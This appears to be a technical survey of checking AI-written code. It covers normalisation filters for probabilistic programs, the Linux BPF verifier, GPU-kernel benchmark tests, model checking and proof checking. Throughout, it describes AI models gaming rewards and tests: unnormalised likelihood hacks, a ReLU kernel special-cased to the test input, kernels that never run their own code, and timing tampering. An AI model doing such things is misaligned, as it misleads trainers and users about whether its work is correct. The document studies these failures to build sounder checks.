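The proof needs x₁ and x₂ to be separate. If both programs used the same y, there would be a single integral over the product of two likelihoods. The induction hypothesis gives the integral of each factor but not of their product.

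For a conditional, let w₁ and w₂ be the weights with which p₀ selects each branch, given the data x₀ that it uses. The likelihood is

Z(x₀, x) = w₁(x₀) Z₁(x) + w₂(x₀) Z₂(x).

Both branches use the same data x, so we can integrate both terms over x. By the induction hypothesis, each branch integrates to 1, which leaves w₁(x₀) + w₂(x₀). This sum is the likelihood of p₀ and integrates to 1 over x₀.

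### What the trainer gains

The safe language fixes log M at zero in the earlier formula for a program's average score, log M + constant − KL(h ‖ q). Maximising the expected score on held-out data therefore minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution to the program's, so a program can improve its score only by describing the data more accurately.

The theorem also covers cases that the numerical test misses. It holds for every input setting and any number of data points, regardless of who wrote the program or how hard they tried to cheat. It has no tolerance, so even a bonus of 0.04 nats is illegal.

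However, the result requires held-out data. The coin experiment scored each program on the flips in its prompt. If those flips are heads, heads, tails, a generator with access to them can write a safe program that gives this sequence probability one. That program has M = 1 and scores log 1 = 0, the highest score available to a normalised model of coin flips, though it would do very badly on fresh data.

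### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns an idealised language, and real software departs from it in several ways.

**Exact real numbers.** Computers store most numbers as floating-point approximations with a largest possible value. In the usual 64-bit format, e⁷¹⁰ overflows to infinity, and a score calculated from it may be infinite or undefined. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that type-checking can't prevent failures like this.

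The rules assume that built-in distributions are correct. If a library computes a density wrongly, programs that use it may have M ≠ 1 without breaking any rule. The idealised language also repairs invalid parameters, for example by replacing a negative standard deviation with 1. Suppose a program draws σ from a standard normal distribution and uses it as a standard deviation. If the real software instead gives zero weight to runs with a negative σ, the program loses half its mass and M = 1/2.

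The idealised language has no recursion and no functions that take other functions as arguments. Karwowski and colleagues warn that recursion might make it undecidable whether a program uses each data point exactly once.

The theorem is about the exact Z(y), while the reward in the coin experiment is an estimate from 500 particles. A generator might learn to write normalised programs whose likelihoods the inference engine tends to overestimate. The researchers expect that models with intractable likelihoods, which need approximate inference, will allow new attacks of this sort.

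The KL result for continuous data assumes that the true distribution has a density, and rounded measurements don't have one. Suppose every measurement is a whole number from 0 to 9. A safe program can use an equal mixture of ten Gaussians centred on these numbers, each with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. It has M = 1, but its density at each whole number is about 40,000, so it scores about 10.6 nats per measurement. Narrowing the Gaussians further would raise the score without limit. The program doesn't meet the definition of likelihood hacking, but a trainer would probably not want to reward it.

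### SafePyMC

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers that approximate the safe language in practice. SafePyMC works on PyMC programs. Running such a program's Python code builds a *model graph*, a data structure that records the model's variables and how they depend on each other. SafePyMC inspects this graph before any inference takes place, and rejects the program if it:

- contains a Potential,
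- defines a custom log-density, which may not integrate to one, or
- observes something other than the data provided.

These conditions are weaker than those of the safe language. None of them requires a program to use each data point only once. A program that observes the flips twice, both times as ordinary coin flips, appears to satisfy all three. So does the program that computes the coin's bias from the flips.

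SafePyMC rejected all 20 of the training-run exploits that the researchers tested it on. However, they had selected these from the programs with the highest rewards, and they note that forbidding Potential is enough to catch all 20. The test therefore confirms that the ban works on the exploits that prompted it, but gives little evidence about other kinds of exploit.

SafePyMC also accepted the one honest program they tried, which put a uniform prior on the bias and then observed the flips. This is almost no evidence about false positives, because a checker that wrongly rejected half of all honest programs would have an even chance of passing the same test. The program is also about the simplest honest model of coin flips, so a checker is less likely to reject it than a more elaborate program.

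In a larger test, SafePyMC processed 37,339 valid programs from the researchers' training runs without crashing, and rejected all 116 that had earned a positive reward. A numerical audit of 108 of these found evidence of likelihood hacking in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22. The larger test is better evidence that SafePyMC catches hacks with conspicuous rewards. But the researchers describe it as an audit and "not a full confusion matrix", so it doesn't give a false positive rate, or a false negative rate for hacks with ordinary rewards.

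A more basic problem is that PyMC programs are Python programs, and Python code can alter almost any object while it runs. For instance, a program could replace the function that computes a coin flip's log-probability. The graph would still show an ordinary coin flip, but the score would come from the replacement. The researchers therefore write that SafePyMC "cannot be made complete". They mean that it can't catch every exploit or, in this report's terms, that it can't be made sound.

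### SafeStan

Stan programs are easier to check, because Stan is a small language of its own and its programs can't rewrite the software that runs them. SafeStan is a prototype checker that Karwowski and colleagues added to the Stan compiler. The user names the *protected* variables, meaning the data that the program has to model, and SafeStan rejects programs that break its rules. Its main prohibitions are:

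| SafeStan forbids | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| "target +=", "jacobian +=", "target()" and functions whose names end in "_lp" | Reading or changing the score directly |
| "reject()" and "fatal_error()" | Discarding runs that the program chooses |
| Observing a protected variable more than once or not at all, or using it before observing it | Double-counting, ignoring or peeking at the data |
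| User-defined distributions in an observation or prior | Densities that don't integrate to one |
| Giving a parameter no prior or several priors, or using it before its prior | Improper or double-counted priors |
| Observations and priors inside loops, or ones that differ between the branches of a conditional | Using different data from one run to the next |

The rules about priors have no counterpart in the safe language, where a latent variable always comes from a sample statement and therefore has a proper distribution. A Stan program declares a parameter and states its prior separately. If it states no prior, Stan treats all values as equally likely, and over an unbounded range such a prior has infinite mass. For example, if a program observes y under a Gaussian with mean β and standard deviation 1, and β has no prior, then Z(y) = 1 for every y and M is infinite. Human modellers often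 leave out the prior because their inferences about β can still be valid, so rejecting programs without one also rejects honest work.

These prohibitions appear to miss at least one kind of unnormalised program. A Stan program can declare that a parameter σ is positive and then give it a standard normal prior. Stan doesn't rescale the prior to account for the missing negative half, so the program has M = 1/2. This is probably harmless in training because cutting off part of a prior can only lower M. Still, it shows why the soundness theorem, which is proved only for an idealised language, doesn't automatically carry over to SafeStan, even though SafeStan's designers intend every program that passes its full check to be normalised.

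### SafeStan during training

To try SafeStan during training, Karwowski and colleagues ran 12 training steps in which a model wrote 4,800 PyMC programs. They translated the programs into Stan and penalised any that failed a text search for suspicious words or a lightweight version of the SafeStan checker. They did not use the full compiler check.

Of the 4,800 programs, 250 failed to run and the other 4,550 all translated. Eight programs received penalties. Five only mentioned Potential in a comment, which has no effect on M, so the text search was probably wrong about them. The lightweight checker caught the other three, which together contained two direct changes to the score and two branches that depended on the data.

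We can't easily tell from this run whether the penalties discouraged hacking. In the two earlier runs without a filter, 3.6% and 4.6% of valid programs contained a Potential. At those rates, roughly 160 to 210 of the 4,550 programs would contain one. Eight penalties could hardly have caused so large a drop. The run probably differed from the earlier ones in some other way, or the translation into Stan may have lost some of the Potentials.

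The researchers also applied the eight-sequence test to 218 programs from runs with the SafeStan filter and found none that were unnormalised. In the runs without a filter, the test had flagged 11 of 961. At that rate, a sample of 218 would contain none about 8% of the time even if the filter did nothing. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Karwowski and colleagues write that SafeStan "suppresses LH under optimisation pressure", where LH is likelihood hacking. In the revised paper, they claim only that the runs "establish integration and rejection behaviour", meaning that the filter worked inside the training loop and rejected some programs, which is all the data support.

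The set-up had two loopholes that a generator could learn to use. First, programs that didn't translate into Stan kept their reward unchecked, so a generator could avoid the filter by using PyMC features that Stan lacks. No program did so in this run. Second, the filter checked the Stan translation, but the reward came from the original PyMC program. If the translator dropped a score term, the filter would accept the harmless translation and the trainer would still reward the original program.

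### A precedent from operating systems

The Linux verifier for BPF programs is a similar filter with a longer history. According to the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, the check has two steps. The verifier first examines the program's control flow, meaning which instructions can follow which. Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* quotes the kernel source, which says this step rejects programs with loops, unreachable instructions, jumps to invalid places, or too many instructions. After applying these syntactic rules, the verifier runs a static analysis that tracks the type and range of the value in each register. For instance, a copy of a memory address still counts as an address, but the sum of two addresses counts only as a plain number.

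Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, called the old ban on loops "heavy-handed" because it excluded a wide range of useful programs. The kernel developer Starovoitov's patch replaced the ban with simulation of each iteration, and added shortcuts that skip parts of the simulation to keep it practical for large loops. The guarantee of halting now depends on much more complicated software. The survey *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that if the verifier skips too much, it can accept a dangerous program.

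A different change did make the verifier unsound. Its stated purpose was to "provide better register bounds", meaning estimates of the range of values a register could hold, but the new code calculated some ranges wrongly. Beattie (2020) reported the flaw in *CVE-2020-8835* after Manfred Paul demonstrated it at the Pwn2Own hacking competition. If the verifier calculates that a register holds at most 10 when it holds 1,000, it can approve a memory access far outside the permitted area. An ordinary user of an affected machine could exploit this to gain administrator privileges, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-8835* (2020). The recommended fix in MITRE's *Linux kernel bpf verifier vulnerability* was to undo the change.

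More recently, researchers have tried to use proofs to reduce the verifier's false positives. In a system called BCF, when the verifier can't show that a step is safe, it pauses while a program outside the kernel looks for a proof. A small checker inside the kernel then examines the proof. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in that checker, some of which would let an attacker forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted.

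Even a correct verdict applies only to the code the verifier examined. Linux translates an approved program into machine code before running it, and *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) describes a case where the translator introduced an error. The approved program had stored a correct memory address, but the machine code overwrote it after a function call and then read from the wrong address.

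## Running the output against tests

Running a program can catch errors introduced in its translation to machine code, because a test exercises that code along with the libraries and hardware it depends on. But a test checks the program only on the inputs it uses. Researchers have measured how many faults the usual tests miss in AI-written GPU kernels.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. A *GPU kernel* is a function that many parallel threads on the chip execute together, usually on large arrays of numbers called *tensors*. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds two lists. It divides the lists into blocks, and a group of threads adds the numbers in each block. If the length of the lists isn't a multiple of the block size, the last block runs past the end, so the kernel needs a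 condition that keeps the surplus threads idle.

### KernelBench's correctness check

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set AI models 250 tasks, from single operations to whole neural networks. Each task comes with a *reference*, a program written in the standard AI library PyTorch, and the model has to write a faster replacement. The benchmark checks the replacement as follows:

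1. Generate random input tensors with the dimensions the task prescribes.
2. Run the reference and the candidate on the same input.
3. Compare their outputs number by number. A reference value r and a candidate value c agree if |r − c| ≤ t + t × |c|, where t is the tolerance.
4. Repeat for five random inputs, and accept the candidate if everything agrees.

Some tolerance is necessary because two correct kernels rarely agree exactly. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding loses the 1, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Kernels split long sums among threads in different ways, so they add the terms in different orders.

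*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gives the tolerance as 0.01, while *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) and *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) give it as 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. The papers are probably describing different versions of the benchmark.

Ouyang and colleagues justify using five inputs with an experiment on 100 generated kernels. Whether they ran five tests or 100, 50 kernels passed every test, 19 produced wrong values on every test, and the rest crashed, didn't compile or returned a tensor of the wrong shape. The extra tests changed no verdicts, but their inputs came from the same range as the first five, so they would miss any fault that appears only outside that range.

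*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 838 published AI-written kernels. Testing on five random inputs rejected 177 of them, and testing on 32 rejected 179 but took about three and a half times as much computing time. Of the 548 kernels that passed on five inputs, 136 disagreed with the reference on ordinary 32-bit numbers in more varied tests. Not all 136 have bugs. One differs from the reference only on extremely small inputs, because it adds 10⁻¹² before a division, a common precaution against dividing by zero. The varied tests flagged another 362 kernels only on 16-bit numbers, mostly because the kernels would not run on them, and their publishers may never have promised 16-bit support.

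### Faults that more draws can't reveal

One KernelBench task is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes normally distributed inputs as the default, but the ReLU task draws every number from between 0 and 1. A kernel that returns its input unchanged therefore passes every test, however many are run. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that does this when the input has the exact dimensions used in the test, and otherwise runs a genuine ReLU. It appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch. Testing it on an input of those dimensions that contains a negative number reveals the error.

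Other faults appear only when the inputs are large. The *softmax* operation turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic e⁸⁹ overflows to infinity, so careful implementations first subtract the largest number from all the numbers, which doesn't change the exact answer. Du and colleagues point out that a kernel that leaves out this step works correctly on inputs below 1.

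Averaging can hide a fault too. In one task, a kernel must multiply each column of a 32,768 × 32,768 table by its own label, +1 or −1, and compute an average error from the results. The AI model Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that applies the labels to rows instead. Each label still multiplies 32,768 random numbers, so the wrong average is almost identical to the correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that this kernel passed even when they rescaled or negated the inputs.

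### An all-zero output that passes

Another KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each row of the output adds up to one, so its entries average 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. With a tolerance of 0.01, the check accepts any value within 0.01 of the correct one, a margin about four thousand times the average entry. Agarwal and colleagues report that the largest correct entry is about 0.000004, so a kernel that returns all zeros passes with this tolerance and also with one of 0.0001.

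The check misses larger errors as the rows get longer. Du and colleagues found that it misses errors of up to 39% of the correct value for rows of 64 numbers, and up to 2,500 times the correct value for rows of 393,216.

Two kernels in the results of Agarwal and colleagues passed this task without computing softmax correctly. One applied it separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its entries average about 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would have caught the error, but the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and seemed to run 283 times faster than PyTorch. The researchers investigated it because no kernel could do the work that quickly. Nobody had trained the models on the benchmark's results.

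A better test for this task measures the error relative to the whole output:

‖c − r‖ / ‖r‖ < 0.02,

where ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r. An all-zero output scores exactly 1 and fails. Agarwal and colleagues also check properties that a correct output must have, such as softmax rows adding up to one. The AI evaluation group METR simply dropped tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) gives the reason that rounding errors are likely to dominate there.

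### Measuring the check with injected faults

Du and colleagues used *mutation analysis* to measure how much KernelBench's check misses. This method inserts small faults into correct programs and counts how many the tests catch. They had a language model write kernels for 188 tasks, kept only those that matched the reference, and altered them with 124 fixed rules. One rule changes a plus to a minus, and another deletes the condition that stops surplus threads. The rules produced 10,303 altered kernels, or *mutants*.

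The researchers discarded 2,050 mutants that didn't compile, duplicated others or were equivalent to the original. Of the remaining 8,253, they kept the 7,384 for which they found an input that makes the mutant fail but not the correct kernel. Without this step, they would have counted it as an error when the check accepted a harmless alteration.

KernelBench's five inputs caught 6,136 of these 7,384 faults and missed the other 1,248 (16.9%). The published breakdown by kind of fault leaves out 22 of the 7,384. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

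| Kind of fault | Example | Faults | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus becomes a minus | 3,349 | 8.7% | 291 |
| Indexing | Two axes change places | 749 | 14.4% | 108 |
| Semantic | Ties go to the wrong element | 858 | 14.9% | 128 |
| Boundary | The last few elements get skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% | 397 |
| Synchronisation | Threads don't wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% | 111 |
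| Precision | Results go into 16 bits instead of 32 | 271 | 78.6% | 213 |

Arithmetic faults usually change most of the output, so almost any input reveals them. Boundary faults are harder to catch because KernelBench's tensors mostly have dimensions that divide evenly into blocks, in which case the code for a partial block never runs. A missing synchronisation step does no harm if the threads happen to finish in the right order, as they usually do on small, regular workloads.

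Precision faults have the highest miss rate because most of them cause errors smaller than the tolerance. Rounding an ordinary number to 16 bits changes it by at most about 0.05%, and the check allows 1%. The fault matters when a result exceeds 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format can hold. The 78.6% miss rate depends heavily on the rule that stores results in 16 bits, which accounts for 183 of the 271 precision faults and 169 of the misses. The other precision rules together have a miss rate of about 50%. Boundary faults, which are much more numerous, account for the most misses overall.

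The overall miss rate of 16.9% reflects the mix of rules, which produced more arithmetic faults than any other kind. A generator that makes mainly boundary mistakes would get more of them past the check. For half the tasks, the check misses less than about 10% of the faults, but for the worst tasks it misses between 40% and 73%.

This doesn't estimate how many accepted kernels are wrong, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer. It sampled three AI-written kernels for each single-operation task, used a language model to look for flaws and write tests for them, and verified the tests by hand. It concluded that KernelBench overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. Some of the kernels it counted as wrong may fail only on other dimensions or memory layouts, which the task doesn't clearly require them to handle.

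### Harsher inputs reject correct kernels

Testing with larger and stranger numbers catches more faults, but it also magnifies the rounding differences between correct kernels. When Du and colleagues multiplied mixed-sign inputs by 300 in sums of 4,096 terms, a correct kernel fell outside the tolerance. Large positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a small total, but their rounding errors remain. The tolerance depends on the size of the total, so it doesn't grow with those errors. Much larger inputs all of the same sign cause no trouble, because the total and the tolerance grow with them.

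*Fuzzing* means testing with many automatically generated inputs, often extreme ones. Du and colleagues reconstructed a fuzzing recipe from Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*. The inputs' sizes span six powers of ten. The recipe caught 86.2% of the injected faults, but it also rejected correct kernels 107 times, so a training system that used it would sometimes penalize correct kernels.

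The reconstruction may be partly to blame. Sarkar compared kernels with a 64-bit reference and set a separate tolerance for each operation and number format. This method caught all nine faulty kernels in the study and passed all 15 correct ones. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that their first guess at the inputs of a different benchmark caused false rejections that the real inputs don't.

Li and colleagues tried 11 testing strategies on an enlarged version of Sarkar's collection, which has 10 faulty kernels and 16 correct ones. Every strategy caught all 10 faults, so the collection is too easy to show which strategy catches the most. But their fullest set of tests also flagged seven of the correct kernels, all when tested on numbers near the top of the 32-bit range. Li and colleagues leave open whether these are false alarms.

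For two of the whole-network tasks, the reference is unreliable. Du and colleagues ran each reference in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the two results differed by more than the tolerance, in one case by as much as 0.74. A kernel that is more accurate than the reference could therefore fail these tasks.

There is no single right tolerance. Veit (2026) argues in *Kernel Contracts* that designers should derive it from the number format and the operation. If they instead set it to the error of an existing kernel, that kernel automatically passes. Zhang and colleagues estimated that rounding in long sums and chained operations can cause errors of up to about 0.0006, and chose a tolerance of 0.001. When they tried 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the fall to the stricter tolerance rejecting correct kernels that add numbers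 in a different order. That is plausible, but comparison with a 32-bit reference can't show whether the kernel or the reference is less accurate.

### Choosing better inputs

KernelBench-Verified, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, varies the inputs only mildly, testing each kernel on the original inputs and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Du and colleagues scored it on 8,215 injected faults, some in whole networks. It caught 8.5 percentage points more of the faults than the original check did. The new inputs contributed 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance 4.5.

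The second figure assumes that the original tolerance was 0.01. If it was 0.0001, KernelBench-Verified loosened the tolerance, which would have let more faults through. The benchmark is better known for cutting GPT-5.5's average speed relative to PyTorch from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, but most of that drop came from running PyTorch in a faster mode.

Multiplying every input by a constant can't expose a fault that depends on the tensor's dimensions. Zhang and colleagues keep the dimensions fixed because programmers legitimately make kernels faster by building them for one size. Whether such a kernel is faulty depends on the property the filter is meant to guarantee. If the property is "computes softmax on rows of 393,216 numbers", failure on other lengths isn't a fault.

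Du and colleagues recorded which faults each input exposes. For each task, they first picked the input that exposed the most faults, then repeatedly added the one that exposed the most remaining faults. To check whether their choices generalise, they also selected inputs using half of the faults and scored them on the other half.

| Inputs per task | All faults caught | Held-out faults caught |
|---|---|---|
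| 5 random (KernelBench) | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Two chosen inputs therefore do much better than five random ones. The best pair usually combines an ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness. The random input is needed because 90 mutants failed only on it. A mostly zero tensor, for instance, can miss a kernel that reads the wrong position, because the value there is usually also zero.

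The held-out faults came from the same 124 rules as the others, so the 94.8% is weak evidence about kinds of mistake that the rules can't produce, or about deliberate shortcuts like GPT-5.5's ReLU.

A language model wrote the targeted inputs, and its success depended on what the researchers told it. Of the 1,154 mutants that had survived the official inputs, the model's inputs caught 42.9% when the researchers warned it only that tests may miss subtle bugs. They caught 61.0% when the researchers described the fault families and how large inputs can safely be, although the researchers also generated more inputs per task in that condition. They caught slightly fewer, 57.3%, when the researchers showed the model some of the actual faults, apparently because it designed its inputs around those examples.

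### Recording whether the kernel ran

Comparing outputs doesn't show how a program produced them. A program can define a GPU kernel, never call it, and compute the correct outputs with PyTorch instead, which isn't what the task asks for. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this among the common forms of reward hacking on KernelBench.

A rule that checks only a program's text is a weak defence against cheating. AutoTriton, a model trained to write kernels in the Triton language, got no reward during training for code without "@triton.jit", the marker that declares a Triton kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Dr. Kernel* that about 10% of its outputs on single-operation tasks still cheated, for example by declaring a kernel and never using it.

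For their own training runs, Liu and colleagues modified the software that launches Triton kernels so that it records each launch. They run every candidate in both PyTorch's training mode and its evaluation mode, because some programs had used the mode to decide whether to skip the computation. If no Triton kernel runs in either mode, they count the candidate as incorrect.

This record shows that a kernel ran, but not that it did anything useful. In one example, a program used its kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The launch check accepts that program, so the researchers added a separate reward for kernels that take over the slow parts of the computation.

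Without such a record, ordinary bugs can also go unnoticed. Li and colleagues describe a published program that contains a custom kernel but does all its computation in PyTorch. The program passed all 24 of their tests. When they called the kernel directly, it returned a tensor of the wrong shape, because the model that wrote it had left out the dimension that separates one image from the next.

Running time is a cruder sign of whether the work took place. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 137 billion operations, which an Nvidia H100 chip can't finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter measured time means the program skipped work or the measurement is wrong, sometimes because the program tampered with it.

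Skipping work can be legitimate, though. Three KernelBench tasks produce zero for every input because their operations cancel out. GPT-5.5's kernels for these tasks simply return zeros, which makes them up to 235 times faster than PyTorch. Those outputs are correct, so Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks from their benchmark.

### Ordinary software and whole systems

Tests for ordinary software usually compare results exactly. Sorting, for example, involves no rounding, so correct programs give the same output, and a program that returns a list of zeros fails. But tests can still miss errors if they leave out some inputs. Du and colleagues cite EvalPlus, a 2023 project that added tests to HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises. The new tests exposed wrong programs that the original tests had accepted, and changed the ranking of the AI models that wrote them.

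Another approach is to test the output inside the system that will use it. Huang and colleagues took 31 kernel-writing tasks from changes that developers had made to real AI software. Their benchmark first runs unit tests, which check the kernel by itself. It then installs the kernel in the full software and measures the accuracy and speed of AI models that run on that software. The accuracy test shows more directly than a fixed tolerance whether numerical errors matter to users. On average, the AI models writing the kernels completed only 18.71% of the tasks.

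But a whole system can also mask faults. When Du and colleagues injected faults into 48 complete neural networks, the official inputs failed to expose 43.0% of the distinct faulty versions, or mutants, compared with 25.7% for smaller tasks. Both figures include some mutants that may be harmless. In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, 90% of mutants went undetected, compared with 11% in ResNet-18, which repeatedly rescales its intermediate results.

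## Model checking and proof checking

Each test run of a parallel program covers only one ordering of its threads' instructions, so tests can miss synchronisation faults, as KernelBench's did. *Model checking* explores every possible ordering. A model checker treats a program as a set of *states*, each recording the value of every variable and the next instruction of every thread, and searches for a state that violates the property being checked.

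### Searching every reachable state

Suppose two threads share some memory, and only one of them may write to it. A flag shows whether the memory is free. Each thread reads the flag, and if the memory is free, it sets the flag to "taken" and starts writing. If the memory is taken, the thread reads the flag again. To keep the example small, a thread that has started writing never stops. A model checker would proceed as follows:

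1. Put the starting state on a list. Here, neither thread has read the flag yet.
2. Take a state off the list and check whether it violates the property, meaning that both threads are writing.
3. If it does, stop and report the steps that led there. These steps are a *counterexample*.
4. If it doesn't, add every state that a single step by either thread can produce, unless the search has already seen it.
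5. Repeat from step 2. If the list runs out, no reachable state violates the property.

The program has nine reachable states, because each of its two threads can be about to read the flag, about to set it, or writing. In one of them, both threads are writing. The counterexample reaches this state in four steps: A reads "free", B reads "free", A sets the flag and writes, and B does the same. Thousands of test runs could miss this sequence if A usually finishes setting the flag before B reads it.

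Processors have an instruction that reads and sets a flag in one indivisible step. If the threads use it, the program has only three reachable states: neither thread is writing, A is writing, or B is writing. None of them violates the property, so the search proves that the property holds. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because programs with finitely many states are a special case that a search can always settle. But the proof covers only the model, not a real program that has a third thread with a different way of taking the memory.

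### Unrolling a loop k times

Real programs usually have too many states to visit one by one, so *bounded model checking* looks for violations only within a fixed number k of loop passes.

Suppose an array has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. A program reads a number n between 0 and 255 from a file and sets the first n slots to zero, one per pass of a loop. The index i starts at 0 and goes up by one each pass. The property to check is that i is never above 7 when the program writes to slot i.

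The checker replaces the loop with k copies of its body, each meaning "if i is less than n, write to slot i and add one to i". It translates these copies into a logical formula that is true exactly when some write goes outside the array. A program called a *solver* then looks for a value of n that makes the formula true. For the first copy, the condition is "n > 0 and 0 > 7", which no n satisfies. For the ninth copy, it is "n > 8 and 8 > 7", which n = 9 satisfies.

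| Copies of the loop body (k) | Slots the copies can write to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 3 | No violation |
| 8 | 0 to 7 | No violation |
| 9 | 0 to 8 | Violation, for example at n = 9 |

The result for k = 8 is correct even though the program is faulty, because the check covers only the first k passes through the loop. To find out whether this limit matters, a checker can use the solver to test whether the loop can continue after k passes. Here it can whenever n is above 8, so the result guarantees nothing about longer runs.

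Now suppose the programmer adds a line that reduces n to 8 if it is larger. With k = 8, the solver finds that the loop can't continue, so finding no violation now rules one out for every run of the program. A filter that doesn't check whether the loop can continue would treat the faulty program and the corrected one alike. For some loops, such as one that handles network messages until someone switches off the machine, no k is large enough.

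### How the number of states grows

In the array example, n and i take one byte each, which gives 256² = 65,536 combinations. If each of the eight slots also holds one byte, there are 256¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations, and every further byte multiplies the total by 256. The program can't reach all of them, but the checker starts without a list of the ones it can reach.

Threads add to the problem. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in about 5.6 trillion.

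A solver avoids much of this work because a single formula covers all values of n together. But the formula grows with every copy of the loop body, and a body with one branch has 2ᵏ paths after k passes, which is over a million at k = 20. Users therefore set a time limit, and if the checker reaches it, they learn nothing about the remaining cases.

The FormAI project, which began in 2023, used ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C, to label a large collection of AI-written programs. Each "vulnerable" label comes with a counterexample that someone can inspect. Programs with no violation found up to the checker's bound, k, and programs on which the checker ran out of time fall into separate categories, and neither category shows that a program is safe. The violation rate from such a study is therefore closer to a lower bound on the true rate, as long as the counterexamples can occur in real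 executions.

The model checker ESBMC can look for standard faults, such as writes outside an array, without instructions. Other properties depend on what the program is for, and someone has to state them formally. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to derive such properties from requirements in ordinary language, and ESBMC to check them. This saves expert time, but the result then also depends on whether Claude translated each requirement correctly.

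### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A proof can cover any number of loop passes without unrolling. In the corrected array program, the loop body runs only when i is less than n, and n is at most 8, so i is at most 7 whenever the program writes. A fact that holds on every pass, like this one, is called an *invariant*. Finding invariants for real software used to take experts years. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

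In that project, Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to write proofs about 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each OSS-Fuzz test has an *entry point*, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The researchers turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the specified properties hold for every input, not only those a fuzzer tries.

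EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each of 239 entry points, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

The proofs are about compiled code, as Smith (2026) points out in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, so they would also expose a fault that the compiler introduced, like the one in Linux's translation of BPF programs. Working at this level makes the proofs long. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a program that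 checks formal proofs. It also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library. Some of the proofs therefore apply to a patched version of the library, not the one people had been running.

The guarantee covers the libraries only as the entry points use them, so it excludes library functions that the entry points never call and applications that call the functions in a different way. It applies to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of processor, for which the compiler produces different code.

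The property also concerns only how the program ends, so a decompression library that always exits normally but returns the wrong file would satisfy it. Ruling that out requires a specification of the correct output. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard, but OpenNET doesn't report similar proofs for the 123 libraries.

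### Lean's kernel

Many of the AI-written proofs that a computer can check are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair that consists of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. So the function

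h ↦ (second part of h, first part of h)

proves "if P and Q, then Q and P". To check this proof, Lean only has to confirm that the types match: h is a pair of type "P and Q", so swapping its parts gives a pair of type "Q and P". The type system of the safe modelling language works in a similar way, but Lean's types can express almost any mathematical statement.

People and AI models rarely write such objects by hand. They use *tactics*, programs that search for a proof and construct the object, called the *proof term*. A tactic can be long, complicated and full of bugs, but a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof term against the rules of the logic. If a tactic or a language model makes a mistake, the proof term has the wrong type and the kernel rejects it.

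It therefore doesn't matter how the generator found the proof. When Anthropic had a team of Claude agents formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, the search took just under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. A reader who doubts the theorem doesn't need to examine that search or trust Claude.

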